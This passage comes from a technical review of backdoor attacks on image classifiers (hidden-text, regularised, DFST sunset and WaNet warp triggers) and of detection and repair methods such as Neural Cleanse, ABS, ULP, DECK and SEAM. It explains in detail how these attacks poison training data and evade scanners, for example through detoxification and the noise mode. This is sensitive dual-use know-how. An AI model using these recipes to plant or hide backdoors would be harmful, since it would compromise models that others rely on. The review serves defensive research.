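| L2 = 10 | 0.9980 | 0.0156 | 0.9911 | 0.0062 |
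| L0 = 5 | 0.9908 | 0.0313 | 0.9614 | 0.0257 |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 0.9900 | 0.0295 | 0.8904 | 0.0286 |

The hidden text scores best by a wide margin. On traffic signs, the L∞ trigger has a slightly lower PASS than the Trojaning attack's trigger, although Li and colleagues write that their triggers score better. Both regularised triggers, L0 and L∞, also score worse than one bright BadNets pixel on every measure in the table. *DeepSweep* (2020), which tests defences based on image transformations, reproduced the L0 trigger and found it still visible as a mark in the bottom right corner.

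The L∞ figures are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give limits of 0.11 to 0.15 in their description of the method and 0.1 in their tables, but write elsewhere that the optimisation gets stuck below 0.6. If 1 means full brightness, as the starting limit of 1 suggests, then 0.1 allows a change of about 25 levels, more than twice the limit on Liao and colleagues' masks.

A program can find regularised triggers that a person might miss. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) converted images into sums of slow and rapid waves. Natural photos contain little of the rapid kind, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and the L2 and L0 triggers add a lot of it. They trained a detector on clean images and on copies damaged with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, without showing it any real triggers. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.99%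 of images with the L2 trigger and all of those with the L0 trigger. The same kind of detector working on plain pixels caught 56% and 0% respectively. The wave-based detector's overall accuracy of about 98.9% implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images, or around 1,100 in a training set of 50,000.

### Neural Cleanse, a search for easy classes

In 2019 *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a backdoor test that a buyer can run with only the finished model and some clean, correctly labelled pictures.

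In a clean network, it takes a large change to make the network classify pictures from every other class as, say, class 28. If the network has a backdoor for class 28, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. The test therefore measures how large a change each class needs and looks for a class that needs a suspiciously small one.

For each class in turn, an algorithm searches for a patch that turns clean images into that class. It applies the patch as

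x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ holds the patch's colours and the mask m says, for each pixel, how far the patch replaces the image (0 for not at all, 1 for completely). The algorithm minimises the classification error for the class under test plus λ times the sum of the mask's entries. It adjusts λ along the way so that more than 99% of the images change class. The sum of the mask's entries is then the size of the smallest patch it found.

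The final step is to find an outlier among these sizes. Suppose a network has seven classes and the sizes are 50, 52, 55, 56, 58, 60 and 12. The median is 55. The distances from it are 5, 3, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 43, and the median of those is 3. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 4.45. Dividing the last class's distance of 43 by 4.45 gives an anomaly index of about 9.7, and none of the other classes exceeds 1.2. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2.

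In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face-recognition model covering 1,283 people.

### What it caught and what it missed

Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their own backdoors, using traffic-sign models with 43 classes. These are the classes it flagged in three settings:

| Trigger | Any source class, target 28 | Source 4 only, target 7 | A separate trigger for every class |
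|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | not tested | 0, 1, 2 | none (highest index 1.37) |
| L2 | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | none (1.80) |
| L0 | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | none (1.22) |
| L∞ | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | none (1.57) |

When the trigger worked on images of any class, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target every time, even though the L2 and L∞ triggers cover the whole image. Making the triggers invisible did not prevent detection, because the test only has to find a small patch that activates the same shortcut, which need not be the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues had already seen this with two models from the Trojaning attack. The original triggers had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, and the search found working substitutes of 311 and 574 in other parts of the image.

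With a single source class, the shortcut helps only images of class 4. The search still looks for one patch that moves every class to class 7, and the other 41 classes have no shortcut, so the patch comes out as large as it would for a class without a backdoor. With a backdoor for every class, all the patches are small and none stands out. In the seven-class example, the class at 12 would go unnoticed if the rest were near 12 too.

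Neither way of evading the test requires an invisible trigger, and Wang and colleagues had described both in their paper. The outlier test broke down when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors. The search still recovered those triggers, and retraining the network on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered patches cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%, even when all 43 classes had backdoors. For backdoors that work only on images from certain source classes, they proposed searching each pair of source and target separately. This worked on MNIST, but traffic signs would need 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. Li and colleagues did not try the pairwise search on their triggers.

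The single-source result is also weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. Neural Cleanse missed class 7, but it flagged two or three other classes in every model, and a cautious buyer might reject the model on that basis. It's unclear how reliable those flags are, because *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false-positive rates, and Li and colleagues show no result for a clean model of the same design.

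The every-class experiment has a smaller problem. Its clean accuracy and success rate for the L0 and L∞ triggers match those of the any-source experiment to four digits, even though one set of figures is an average over 43 triggers and the other comes from a single trigger. One set was probably copied by mistake.

Li and colleagues also argue that a defender can't make a network unlearn their triggers, because the recovered patches look too different from the real ones. They did not test this, and evidence from the Trojaning models suggests otherwise. The patches recovered from those models also looked different from the real triggers, yet one epoch of retraining with them cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 3.7% in one model and from 97.6% to 0% in the other.

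Neural Cleanse has done worse in other researchers' tests. In *DeepSweep*, it failed to identify the target class for the L2 and L0 triggers on CIFAR-10, even though they worked on images of any class. CIFAR-10's smaller number of classes may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues had noticed that large triggers were harder to detect when there were fewer classes, because images then need less change to cross into an innocent class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that the search can get stuck and miss even the visible patches it was built to find, and that a universal perturbation can make an unpoisoned class look easy to reach. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a faint trigger whose target class stayed below the threshold on six datasets, with indices from 0.09 to 1.76. Researchers still commonly test new attacks against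 Neural Cleanse, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a version of it.

### 1,980 signs with the wrong number

The hidden text changed no pixel value by more than 3 levels, but it evaded Neural Cleanse only with a very large number of false labels. In the single-source test, Li and colleagues put the text, this time 600 characters long, into copies of all 1,980 training images of class 4 and labelled the copies as class 7. In the dataset's usual numbering, these classes are the 70 and 100 km/h speed limits.

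Class 7 has about 1,440 genuine images in the standard training set. After the attack, 3,420 images carry its label, and 58% of them show a 70 sign. The L0 and L∞ triggers needed half as many copies, 990, which lowers the share of 70 signs to 41%. If the target class were of average size, about 912 images, these shares would be 68% and 52%.

The two signs look alike, with black digits in a red ring, so someone skimming the folder could miss a few mislabelled ones. But they would almost certainly notice that most of the signs labelled 100 show 70. The clean originals also stay in the training set under their true label, class 4, so a program that compares image fingerprints, such as perceptual hashes, could list all 1,980 near-identical pairs with contradictory labels.

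The any-source attacks look even worse. Their poisoning rate of 10% adds about 4,360 poisoned images, all labelled 28, to the 39,209 clean ones. If class 28 were of average size, more than four in five of its images would then be mislabelled. The every-class attack spreads its false labels across all the classes. If its rates of 1% and 5% count images within each class, an average class gains about 9 mislabelled images at the lower rate and 46 at the higher, which a person could easily overlook.

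As with BadNets, none of this matters when a dishonest cloud provider trains the model and keeps the data. An attacker who can only contribute images would be better off on CIFAR-10, where 200 relabelled images added to a target class of 5,000 would make up about 4% of it.

### Rotation, resizing and compression

Data hidden in an image's lowest bits is fragile. The tutorial *Information Hiding Techniques* (2008) warns that converting the image to JPEG can destroy the data. Rotating or resizing the image does similar damage, because the software computes each new pixel as a rounded average of several old ones, and the half-level shifts up and down largely cancel.

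*Poison Ink* (2021), which proposes a rival attack that hides its trigger along the edges of objects, tested how much of the hidden-text backdoor survives. The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and poisoned 10% of the training images. Here are the success rates, in per cent, after someone processes the triggered test images:

| Trigger | No processing | Flip | Shrink and pad | Rotate by 15° | Crop and resize |
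|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 97.32 | 97.22 | 11.12 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| BadNets patch | 100 | 99.98 | 31.46 | 6.08 | 55.34 |
| Blend | 99.98 | 99.96 | 96.40 | 69.72 | 89.46 |

Rotating images by 15 degrees disabled the hidden-text backdoor, even though the network had been trained on randomly transformed images, which should help a backdoor survive such processing. The rotation reduced accuracy on clean photos only from 80.64% to 77.82%.

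On CIFAR-10 the hidden text barely worked in this comparison, with a success rate of 14.93% before any processing. *Poison Ink* suggests that the network treated the bits as random noise. The reason may be that the trigger was weak. The similarity scores correspond to a mean squared change of 0.5, the result of overwriting exactly one layer of bits, since half the values then move by 1 and the rest stay the same. By the rough measure used above, one layer has a strength of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 41 for Li and colleagues' 500 characters. A 224 × 224 photo has 49 times as many values, so one layer there is √49 = 7 times as strong. That would explain why the same method worked on ImageNet, although the random transformations during training must have harmed it on both datasets.

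Regularised triggers withstand image transformations better, presumably because they change the pixels by more. *DeepSweep* tested the L2 and L0 triggers on CIFAR-10, where they succeeded 98.5% and 99% of the time, respectively, without a defence. Flipping the image reduced these rates to 96.5% and 97.5%. Shrinking and padding it reduced the L2 trigger's rate to 73.5% but hardly affected the L0 trigger. Randomly combining shifts, rotations and scaling reduced the rates to 64.5% and 25%.

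To do better, the defender has to change the model as well. *DeepSweep* retrains it for five epochs on 10,000 clean images distorted with six transformations, then applies three of those transformations to every image the model receives. This reduced the success rates to 18% for the L2 trigger and 8% for the L0 trigger, and lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to between 81% and 82.5%. These figures come from 200 test images per attack, and both attacks were among the three used to choose the transformations, so an unfamiliar trigger might succeed more often. Five other backdoors that were not used in that choice also had success rates of 18% or less after the defence, but their triggers were visible patches, squares and watermarks.

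## Feature-space triggers and controlled detoxification, 2020 to 2021

Li and colleagues hid the same text in every poisoned image, so the network had one fixed pattern to learn. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues built a trigger that makes a photo look as if it was taken at sunset, which changes the pixels differently in every image. They presented the attack, known as DFST, at the AAAI conference in 2021.

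As in BadNets, the attacker has the training data, trains the model and releases it to the public. The attacker can choose any class as the target, and the trigger should work on images from all the other classes.

### Changes that depend on the image

Cheng and colleagues call an attack a feature-space attack if the difference between a triggered image and its original varies from image to image, and a pixel-space attack if that difference is the same for every image.

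Liao and colleagues' masks are clearly pixel-space triggers, since they add the same numbers to every image. Blending is harder to classify because its change depends on the image. At a ratio of 0.2, a pattern pixel of 50 lowers an image pixel of 200 by 30 levels but one of 100 by only 10. Read literally, the definition covers Blend and even a pasted patch, and Cheng and colleagues count the older pixel attacks as instances of it. They add that a badly designed transformation, such as one whose changes are linear combinations of the input, will probably be easy to notice and defend against. DFST differs from the earlier attacks mainly in using a neural network to make the change.

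### The sunset generator

That network comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating pictures from one style into another. CycleGAN can learn the sunset look from two unrelated sets of pictures, so it doesn't need photos of the same scene at noon and at dusk, which rarely exist. Cheng and colleagues used 10% of the training images from each class as one set and 250 sunset photos from a public weather dataset as the other.

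Four networks train together. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, and another turns sunset pictures into ordinary ones. Each pile also has a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a picture really belongs to the pile. The generators train on three kinds of loss:

- The adversarial loss is low when the discriminator takes a generated picture for a real one.
- The cycle loss turns a picture into a sunset and back again, then measures how far the result is from the original. Without it, the generator could satisfy the discriminator by producing the same attractive sunset for every input.
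- The identity loss gives the sunset generator a picture that already shows a sunset, and penalises any change.

The cycle loss usually has ten times the weight of the identity loss. Training took about five hours on a single graphics card. The attacker then keeps the sunset generator secret and runs a photo through it to activate the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues argue that a defender may have to reconstruct the generator to confirm that a backdoor exists.

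### The model learned only a purple tint

They first poisoned the model in the ordinary way. They ran a small share of the training images through the generator, labelled the results as the target class and trained until both clean accuracy and attack success were high.

The backdoor worked, but the model had learned the slight purple cast of the generated pictures instead of the sunset look. The cast was enough to predict the false labels, and a plain colour filter that made any picture purplish activated the backdoor just as well. Once the tint had brought the loss down, training put little pressure on the model to learn anything subtler, so an elaborate trigger can produce a very simple backdoor.

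That simplicity made it detectable by ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a scanner from 2019 that needs the finished model and a few clean images. ABS raises the output of one neuron at a time well beyond its normal value and checks whether the model misclassifies the images. Suppose a neuron normally produces values between 0 and 3. If setting it to 10 makes frogs, ships and horses all come out as "truck", the neuron is suspicious. ABS then searches for a change to the input that excites this neuron, either a small patch or a filter that recomputes each pixel from its surroundings. If such a change makes the model misclassify clean images, ABS reports a backdoor. In the poisoned model, ABS reconstructed a colour transformation equivalent to the purple filter.

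### Detoxification, step by step

Cheng and colleagues responded by training the model on purple pictures with their true labels. A purple frog labelled "frog" contradicts the rule that purple means the target class. The sunset frog with the false label stays in the training set, so the model can reduce the loss on both pictures only by learning a feature that the sunset frog has and the purple frog lacks. The attacker first has to find out which simple feature the model learned, using a method similar to a backdoor scanner's.

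**Finding the compromised neurons.** The attacker runs clean images and their triggered versions through the model and compares each neuron's activity. A neuron counts as compromised if the increase δ passes two tests:

δ > λ · (highest activity in the layer on clean images)

δ > γ · (the neuron's own activity on the clean image)

Suppose the highest activity in the layer is 10, λ is 0.2 and γ is 1. A neuron that rises from 1 to 5 passes both tests, because its increase of 4 is more than 2 (λ times the highest activity) and more than 1 (γ times its own starting activity). A neuron that rises from 0.01 to 0.5 fails the first test, because 0.49 is less than 2. A neuron that rises from 8 to 10.5 passes the first test but fails the second, because 2.5 is less than 8. In a convolutional layer, the attacker treats each filter's whole output map as one neuron and adds up its values.

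**Training a feature injector.** The attacker then trains a small image-to-image network to reproduce whatever excites the compromised neurons. Its training minimises

−w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

where the weights w set the importance of four terms:

- f₁ is the compromised neuron's activity on the altered image. The minus sign means that training pushes it up.
- f₂ is the change in the activity of the layer's other neurons. Keeping it small isolates the feature that belongs to the compromised neuron.
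- f₃ is the SSIM score between the original and the altered image, which should stay high. Cheng and colleagues preferred SSIM to a pixel distance because a change of style alters almost every pixel, even when a person sees nearly the same picture.
- f₄ is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target class. It is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9, so the feature has to activate the backdoor.

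The printed algorithm uses the plain difference for f₂, which would reward lowering the other neurons' activity. The paper's text describes keeping that activity unchanged, so the working version presumably uses the size of the difference.

The attacker runs clean images through the injector, adds the results to the training set with their true labels, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, each round used 50 images per class, or 1% of the training set.

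The model may now settle on another simple feature, so the attacker repeats the process, starting with a new comparison of neurons. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the first two rounds produced mainly colour filters, and the third produced a more complex and subtler change. The process ends when the injector can no longer reach a low loss or the attacker runs out of computing time. The rounds took one to two and a half hours in total.

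The injector's design limits which features detoxification can remove, and Cheng and colleagues made the injector slightly simpler than the sunset generator. This is probably necessary, because an injector as capable as the generator could learn to produce the sunset look itself. Retraining on sunset pictures with true labels would then erase the backdoor.

### Results on nine models

They attacked nine pretrained classifiers. The figures below, in per cent, come from after the first poisoning and before detoxification:

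| Images | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 98.5 |
| Traffic signs | NiN | 96.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Traffic signs | VGG | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet32 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| VGG-Face, 20 people | VGG | 83.1 | 80.7 | 85.2 |
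| VGG-Face, 20 people | ResNet50 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 92.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | ResNet101 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 99.0 |

The attack had its lowest success rates on faces, where clean accuracy also fell by about 2.5 points. Cheng and colleagues write that they tested 200 images per application, but the test sets were probably larger, because any share of 200 images is a multiple of 0.5% and the reported 97.8% is not.

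Detoxification hardly weakened the attack, which still succeeded 97.0% to 99.9% of the time on the six CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models. Clean accuracy fell a little more than it appears from the table. The detoxified NiN and ResNet32 models scored 89.9% and 90.0% on CIFAR-10, between one and two percentage points below the original networks.

In the VGG network trained on traffic signs, the number of compromised neurons fell with each round, especially in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. The number of neurons from which the injector could still recover a working trigger fell faster. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the remaining neurons represent the trigger jointly, so optimising any one of them no longer reveals it. They trained the injector on one neuron at a time, so a method that works on groups of neurons might recover more triggers.

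The backdoor also survived treatment that would have destroyed Li and colleagues' hidden text. Cheng and colleagues retrained the six detoxified models on adversarially perturbed images, a standard way to make networks more robust. DFST still succeeded at least 94.3% of the time, while the success rate of a simple colour-filter backdoor fell in one case from 99.2% to 41.6%. Changing the brightness, saturation or contrast of the triggered images by 20% made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues write that no transformation lowered the success rate, but their figures for ResNet32 on traffic signs show a fall from 99% to 88% after shrinking and padding, and to 71% under the strongest noise. That noise also cut clean accuracy from 92% to 65%, so it would be impractical as a defence.

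### Three scanners that missed it

Cheng and colleagues tried three scanners on the finished models and put further details in a public code repository.

Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92, all below its threshold of 2. The paper attributes this to the trigger changing the whole image, which makes the equivalent patch large. That can't be the full reason, because Li and colleagues' L2 trigger also covered the whole image and Neural Cleanse still found a small substitute for it. Detoxification may have removed such substitutes, but the paper gives only one index per model, so the results before and after detoxification can't be compared.

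Before detoxification, ABS caught five of the nine models, using between one and five neurons in each, but afterward it caught none. It had missed the other four models, including all three with large images, even before detoxification, so the test doesn't show whether detoxification had any effect on them.

The third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), classifies a suspect model by its outputs on a set of artificial images, without trying to reconstruct a trigger. Its developers train these images on many clean and backdoored models until the two kinds of model respond to them differently. Cheng and colleagues trained ULP on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models from TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors that also helped to fund their work. It reached 95% accuracy on those training models but missed all three DFST models they tried. This is the weakest of the three results,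 because ULP was not trained on any DFST models, they tested only three, and accuracy on the training models is poor evidence of how well the scanner works on new ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that making enough detoxified models to train it on was impractical.

### A sunset truck labelled "bird"

Cheng and colleagues define a backdoor attack as stealthy if the triggered image still looks like a natural member of its original class, so a perfect classifier would give it the same label as before. The target label in a stealthy attack is therefore wrong by definition. If a truck at sunset is still plainly a truck, then "bird" is the wrong label for it. A trigger that turned the truck into a convincing bird would make the label right, but the attack would not be stealthy.

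To test for stealth, they gave triggered images to the nine networks before any poisoning. The networks recognised the true class in 55% to 88% of cases with DFST's trigger, compared with 16% to 68% for an Instagram-style colour filter and 41% to 67% for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. DFST did best on eight of the nine networks and came last on ImageNet, by only 2 or 3 points.

These results also show that the sunset look is a substantial change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 92% on ordinary pictures to between 55% and 61% on triggered ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the networks never having seen sunset pictures, which is plausible. The test doesn't measure how noticeable the change is to people, for which they offer only sample pictures and their own judgement that DFST looks more natural than earlier triggers. *DEFEAT* (2022), which proposes a rival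 attack, objects that detoxification may make the poisoned image more noticeable.

Cheng and colleagues criticise earlier attacks because anyone who inspects the training set can easily discover them. Their own images have the same weakness. On their conference poster, Cheng and colleagues state that they switch the labels of the sunset images to the target class, while the detoxification images keep their correct labels. The paper's image counts give a rough idea of the result, assuming that the attacker adds altered copies from every class and that the target class is of average size:

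| Images | Sunset copies | Size relative to the original training set | Share of the target class with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2% | 15% |
| Traffic signs | 4,300 | 11% | 81% |
| VGG-Face, 20 people | 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 500 | 5% | 30% |

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still describes dirty-label attacks as detectable because the label doesn't match the image. As in BadNets, though, the victim downloads only the finished model and never sees the labels. An attacker who could only contribute pictures would also struggle to carry out detoxification, because each round requires access to the model's neurons. They would have to run it on a surrogate model and hope the victim's model behaved the same way.

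A defender who does have the training data can find these images without reading the labels. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who include three of DFST's four inventors, ran 14 attacks against a range of defences. Three of the four programs that screened the training data found every DFST image, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The fourth, SCAn, found none and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. The most precise of the three, activation clustering, flagged no clean images on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on traffic signs. These programs look for latent separation, so detoxification evidently left the sunset images grouped separately inside the network even after it had removed the tint.

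*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses suspected poisoned images to counter the backdoor instead of deleting them. It relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Early in training, it holds the loss of each image near a fixed value. The poisoned images fall below that value anyway, and the method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Later it trains in reverse on those images, raising their loss so that the network forgets the link between trigger and target. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, it reduced DFST's success rate from 99.76% to 5.33% and clean accuracy from 82.50% to 79.78%.

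### Later scanners

Someone who has only the model is in a worse position, as later tests of the same scanners confirm. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports that ABS, run on 30 clean and 30 DFST models for CIFAR-10, missed 24 of the backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model. An accuracy of 58% is little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues give the scores of individual models. Pixel is a later variant of the search for a small trigger:

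| Scanner | Reports a backdoor above | CIFAR-10, clean model | CIFAR-10, DFST | Traffic signs, clean model | Traffic signs, DFST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 | 1.53 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| Pixel | 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| ABS | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

Only Pixel on CIFAR-10 passed its threshold, and only barely. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse barely distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one. ABS scored the DFST models clearly higher than the clean ones, which suggests that a lower threshold could detect them, but the larger sample in *BEAGLE* makes this look less promising. There, ABS's reconstructed triggers worked on average 53% of the time on DFST models and 30% on clean ones, with standard deviations of 28 and 18 points, so the two groups overlap considerably.

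*BEAGLE* takes a forensic approach, assuming that investigators have already caught some models with the same kind of backdoor, along with ten triggered images for each. It uses an image generator to help split each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger. It then summarises the triggers' typical properties and penalises candidates outside the usual range during the scanner's search. With five example models per attack, this raised the ABS scanner's accuracy on DFST from 58% to 92%. The improved scanner missed 5 of the 30 backdoors and flagged no clean models.

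A defender doesn't need the attacker's secret generator, since an approximation learned from examples is enough. But someone must have detected the attack before, and the improved search is so flexible that it also finds working triggers in clean models. Those triggers succeeded 79% of the time on average, not far below the 88% threshold at which ABS reports a backdoor.

Other researchers tried to find style-like triggers without examples. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) introduces FeatureRE, which trains an image-to-image network to act as the trigger while searching for a small set of internal features that take nearly the same values on every triggered image. The network is much like Cheng and colleagues' feature injector. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models with colour-filter backdoors,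 FeatureRE detected 18 and ABS detected 13.

FeatureRE's experiments did not include DFST, which would probably be a harder test. By default, FeatureRE allows the trigger to occupy only about 5% of the internal features, whereas detoxification is meant to spread it over more neurons. In a separate test, an attacker who trained specifically to evade FeatureRE cut its accuracy from 98% to 65%, but this also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

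*UNICORN* (2023) generalises the patch formula that Neural Cleanse uses. It first converts the image into some other representation φ(x), applies the mask and pattern there, and converts the result back:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

The formula describes an ordinary patch when φ leaves the image unchanged, and it can also describe a change of style when φ maps the image to a network's internal features.

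A wider search has drawbacks. *BAN* (2024) found that FeatureRE, UNICORN and a third advanced scanner did worse than Neural Cleanse on BadNets and Blend, perhaps because simple triggers show up less strongly in the deep features. A flexible search can also exploit weak spots in clean models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that patches can succeed more than 50% of the time on object-detection models that nobody has tampered with. It also describes attackers who train patch backdoors to respond only to one exact pattern, so that a scanner has to recover nearly the right trigger. Detoxification similarly trains a model to ignore imitations of a style trigger.

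Most of these scanners, including Neural Cleanse, look for one class that stands out from the rest, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025). An attack that removes the easy ways to get the model to predict its target class makes that class stand out less. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) finds that Neural Cleanse detects BadNets well but does poorly on more complex triggers.

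Detoxification may not fully explain DFST's results. Zhang and colleagues measured how linear each backdoor is by adding noise to the input of the network's compromised part and checking how closely the changes in its output follow a straight line. BadNets scored 0.99 out of 1, DFST 0.79 and a model without a backdoor 0.47. They found that attacks with low scores tend to escape more defences. A plain Instagram filter, which involves no detoxification, scored 0.82, so most of the difference between DFST and BadNets seems to come from using a change of style as the trigger.

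### Repairing the model

A user can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *DECK* (2022) uses a method close to detoxification. It encodes images, changes their internal features with separate filters for each region, and decodes the results into pictures, searching for changes that make the model misclassify them. Then it retrains the model on these pictures with their true labels. Unlike the attacker's injector, the defender's transformation doesn't have to stay simpler than the sunset generator.

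The experiments used 5% of the clean training data and DFST models after one and three rounds of detoxification. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Model | Before repair | NAD | ANP | Retraining on ABS triggers | DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, one round | 97.60 | 60.44 | 20.67 | 84.11 | 14.22 |
| ResNet32, three rounds | 95.33 | 17.33 | 90.11 | 37.78 | 12.22 |
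| VGG13, one round | 95.89 | 24.56 | 89.56 | 33.78 | 2.00 |
| VGG13, three rounds | 97.44 | 55.33 | 96.11 | 66.67 | 5.67 |

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to imitate it, and ANP switches off neurons that look sensitive to the backdoor. More detoxification did not reliably make the backdoor harder to remove. On VGG13, all four defenses did worse against three rounds of detoxification than against one, but on ResNet32 only ANP did. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker can make the attack stronger simply by spending more computing time on it.

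Results for the same repair method also differ widely between papers. After repair with NAD, DFST's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.46% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 21.4% in *BEAGLE* and 35.21% in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. On traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues measured 77.82% after NAD. The tests used different networks, poisoning rates and amounts of clean data, so a single figure for how well DFST survives repair would mean little. Of the four repair methods Zhang and colleagues tried, only SEAM worked on both datasets. SEAM makes the model forget what it has learned, then restores its normal task from clean data. It left success rates of 3.98% on CIFAR-10 and 0.31% on traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively.

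## Warped and image-specific triggers, and tests with human viewers, 2020 to 2026

DFST's sunset-style trigger changed every image differently, but it required a generator, hours of detoxification and access to the model's neurons. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a much simpler method, warping each image slightly. Patches, blended cartoons and noise add something to an image, and people are good at spotting things that don't belong. Nguyen and Tran argue that people are bad at noticing small distortions of shape, which neural networks detect easily.

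### A smooth warp

WaNet's trigger is a warping field M. For each pixel it holds two numbers, a sideways shift and a vertical shift, and the pixel takes its new value from the shifted position in the original image. The attacker creates the field once and uses it for every image:

M = φ(↑(ψ(rand(k, k, 2)) × s))

From the inside out:

- rand(k, k, 2) draws a random sideways and vertical shift, between −1 and 1, for each point of a k × k grid laid over the image.
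- ψ divides these numbers by their average absolute size, and the strength s then rescales them.
- ↑ stretches the small grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, so neighbouring pixels move almost together.
- φ clips the shifts so that no pixel takes its value from outside the image.

The main experiments used k = 4 and s = 0.5. Suppose the random numbers are 0.1, −0.4, 0.8 and −0.3. ψ divides them by their average absolute value, 0.4, to give 0.25, −1, 2 and −0.75, and multiplying by s gives 0.125, −0.5, 1 and −0.375. If the unit is one pixel, as the description implies, the grid points move by half a pixel on average.

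A shifted position usually falls between two pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the two. Suppose a pixel of 200 has a right-hand neighbour of 100, and the field shifts it 0.3 of a pixel to the right. Its new value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. In a patch of clear sky, where both values are 200, nothing changes. The field is the same for all images, but the pixel changes depend on where the edges are in each image, so WaNet uses a feature-space trigger in Cheng and colleagues' sense.

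Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible by eye when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. If either is too small, the network treats the warped pictures as ordinary labelling mistakes and the attack success rate drops. With 10% of the images warped and relabelled, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.78% on traffic signs, with clean accuracies of 94.15% and 98.97%. Eight random fields gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-10, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a good one.

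### The noise mode

Networks trained only on clean and warped images reached similar results, but Neural Cleanse detected them and reconstructed patterns of a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the networks had learned pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself, much as the first DFST models had learned a purple tint.

Their remedy resembles detoxification, but it takes place during ordinary training. Each image goes at random into one of three modes:

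| Mode | Probability | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | unchanged | true |
| Attack | 10% | warped with M | target |
| Noise | 20% | warped with M plus a fresh random shift at every pixel | true |

The noise images contain similar pixel-level traces but not the exact smooth warp, so the traces no longer predict the target label. The trained CIFAR-10 model classified 93.55% of these noise images correctly. Neural Cleanse gave WaNet models an index below its threshold of 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the index was lower than for clean models.

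Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls training and hands over a finished model. Nothing in the table strictly requires that control, since someone could add both the warped images and the noise images to a public dataset, but the paper's results don't cover that case.

### A different pattern for every image

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, assume a weaker attacker, who can only alter and relabel some training images. (This is a different group from the one that hid text in the lowest bits.) They noticed that many defences look for one pattern shared by all poisoned images, so they designed a trigger that differs from image to image.

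The attacker trains two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns an almost identical image. A decoder recovers the string from that image. The training loss penalises both visible changes and errors in the recovered string. The attacker then runs the encoder on the images to be poisoned, and the victim's classifier learns to associate the hidden string with the target class. Training the encoder on ImageNet photos took about seven and a half hours, and encoding an image takes 0.2 seconds.

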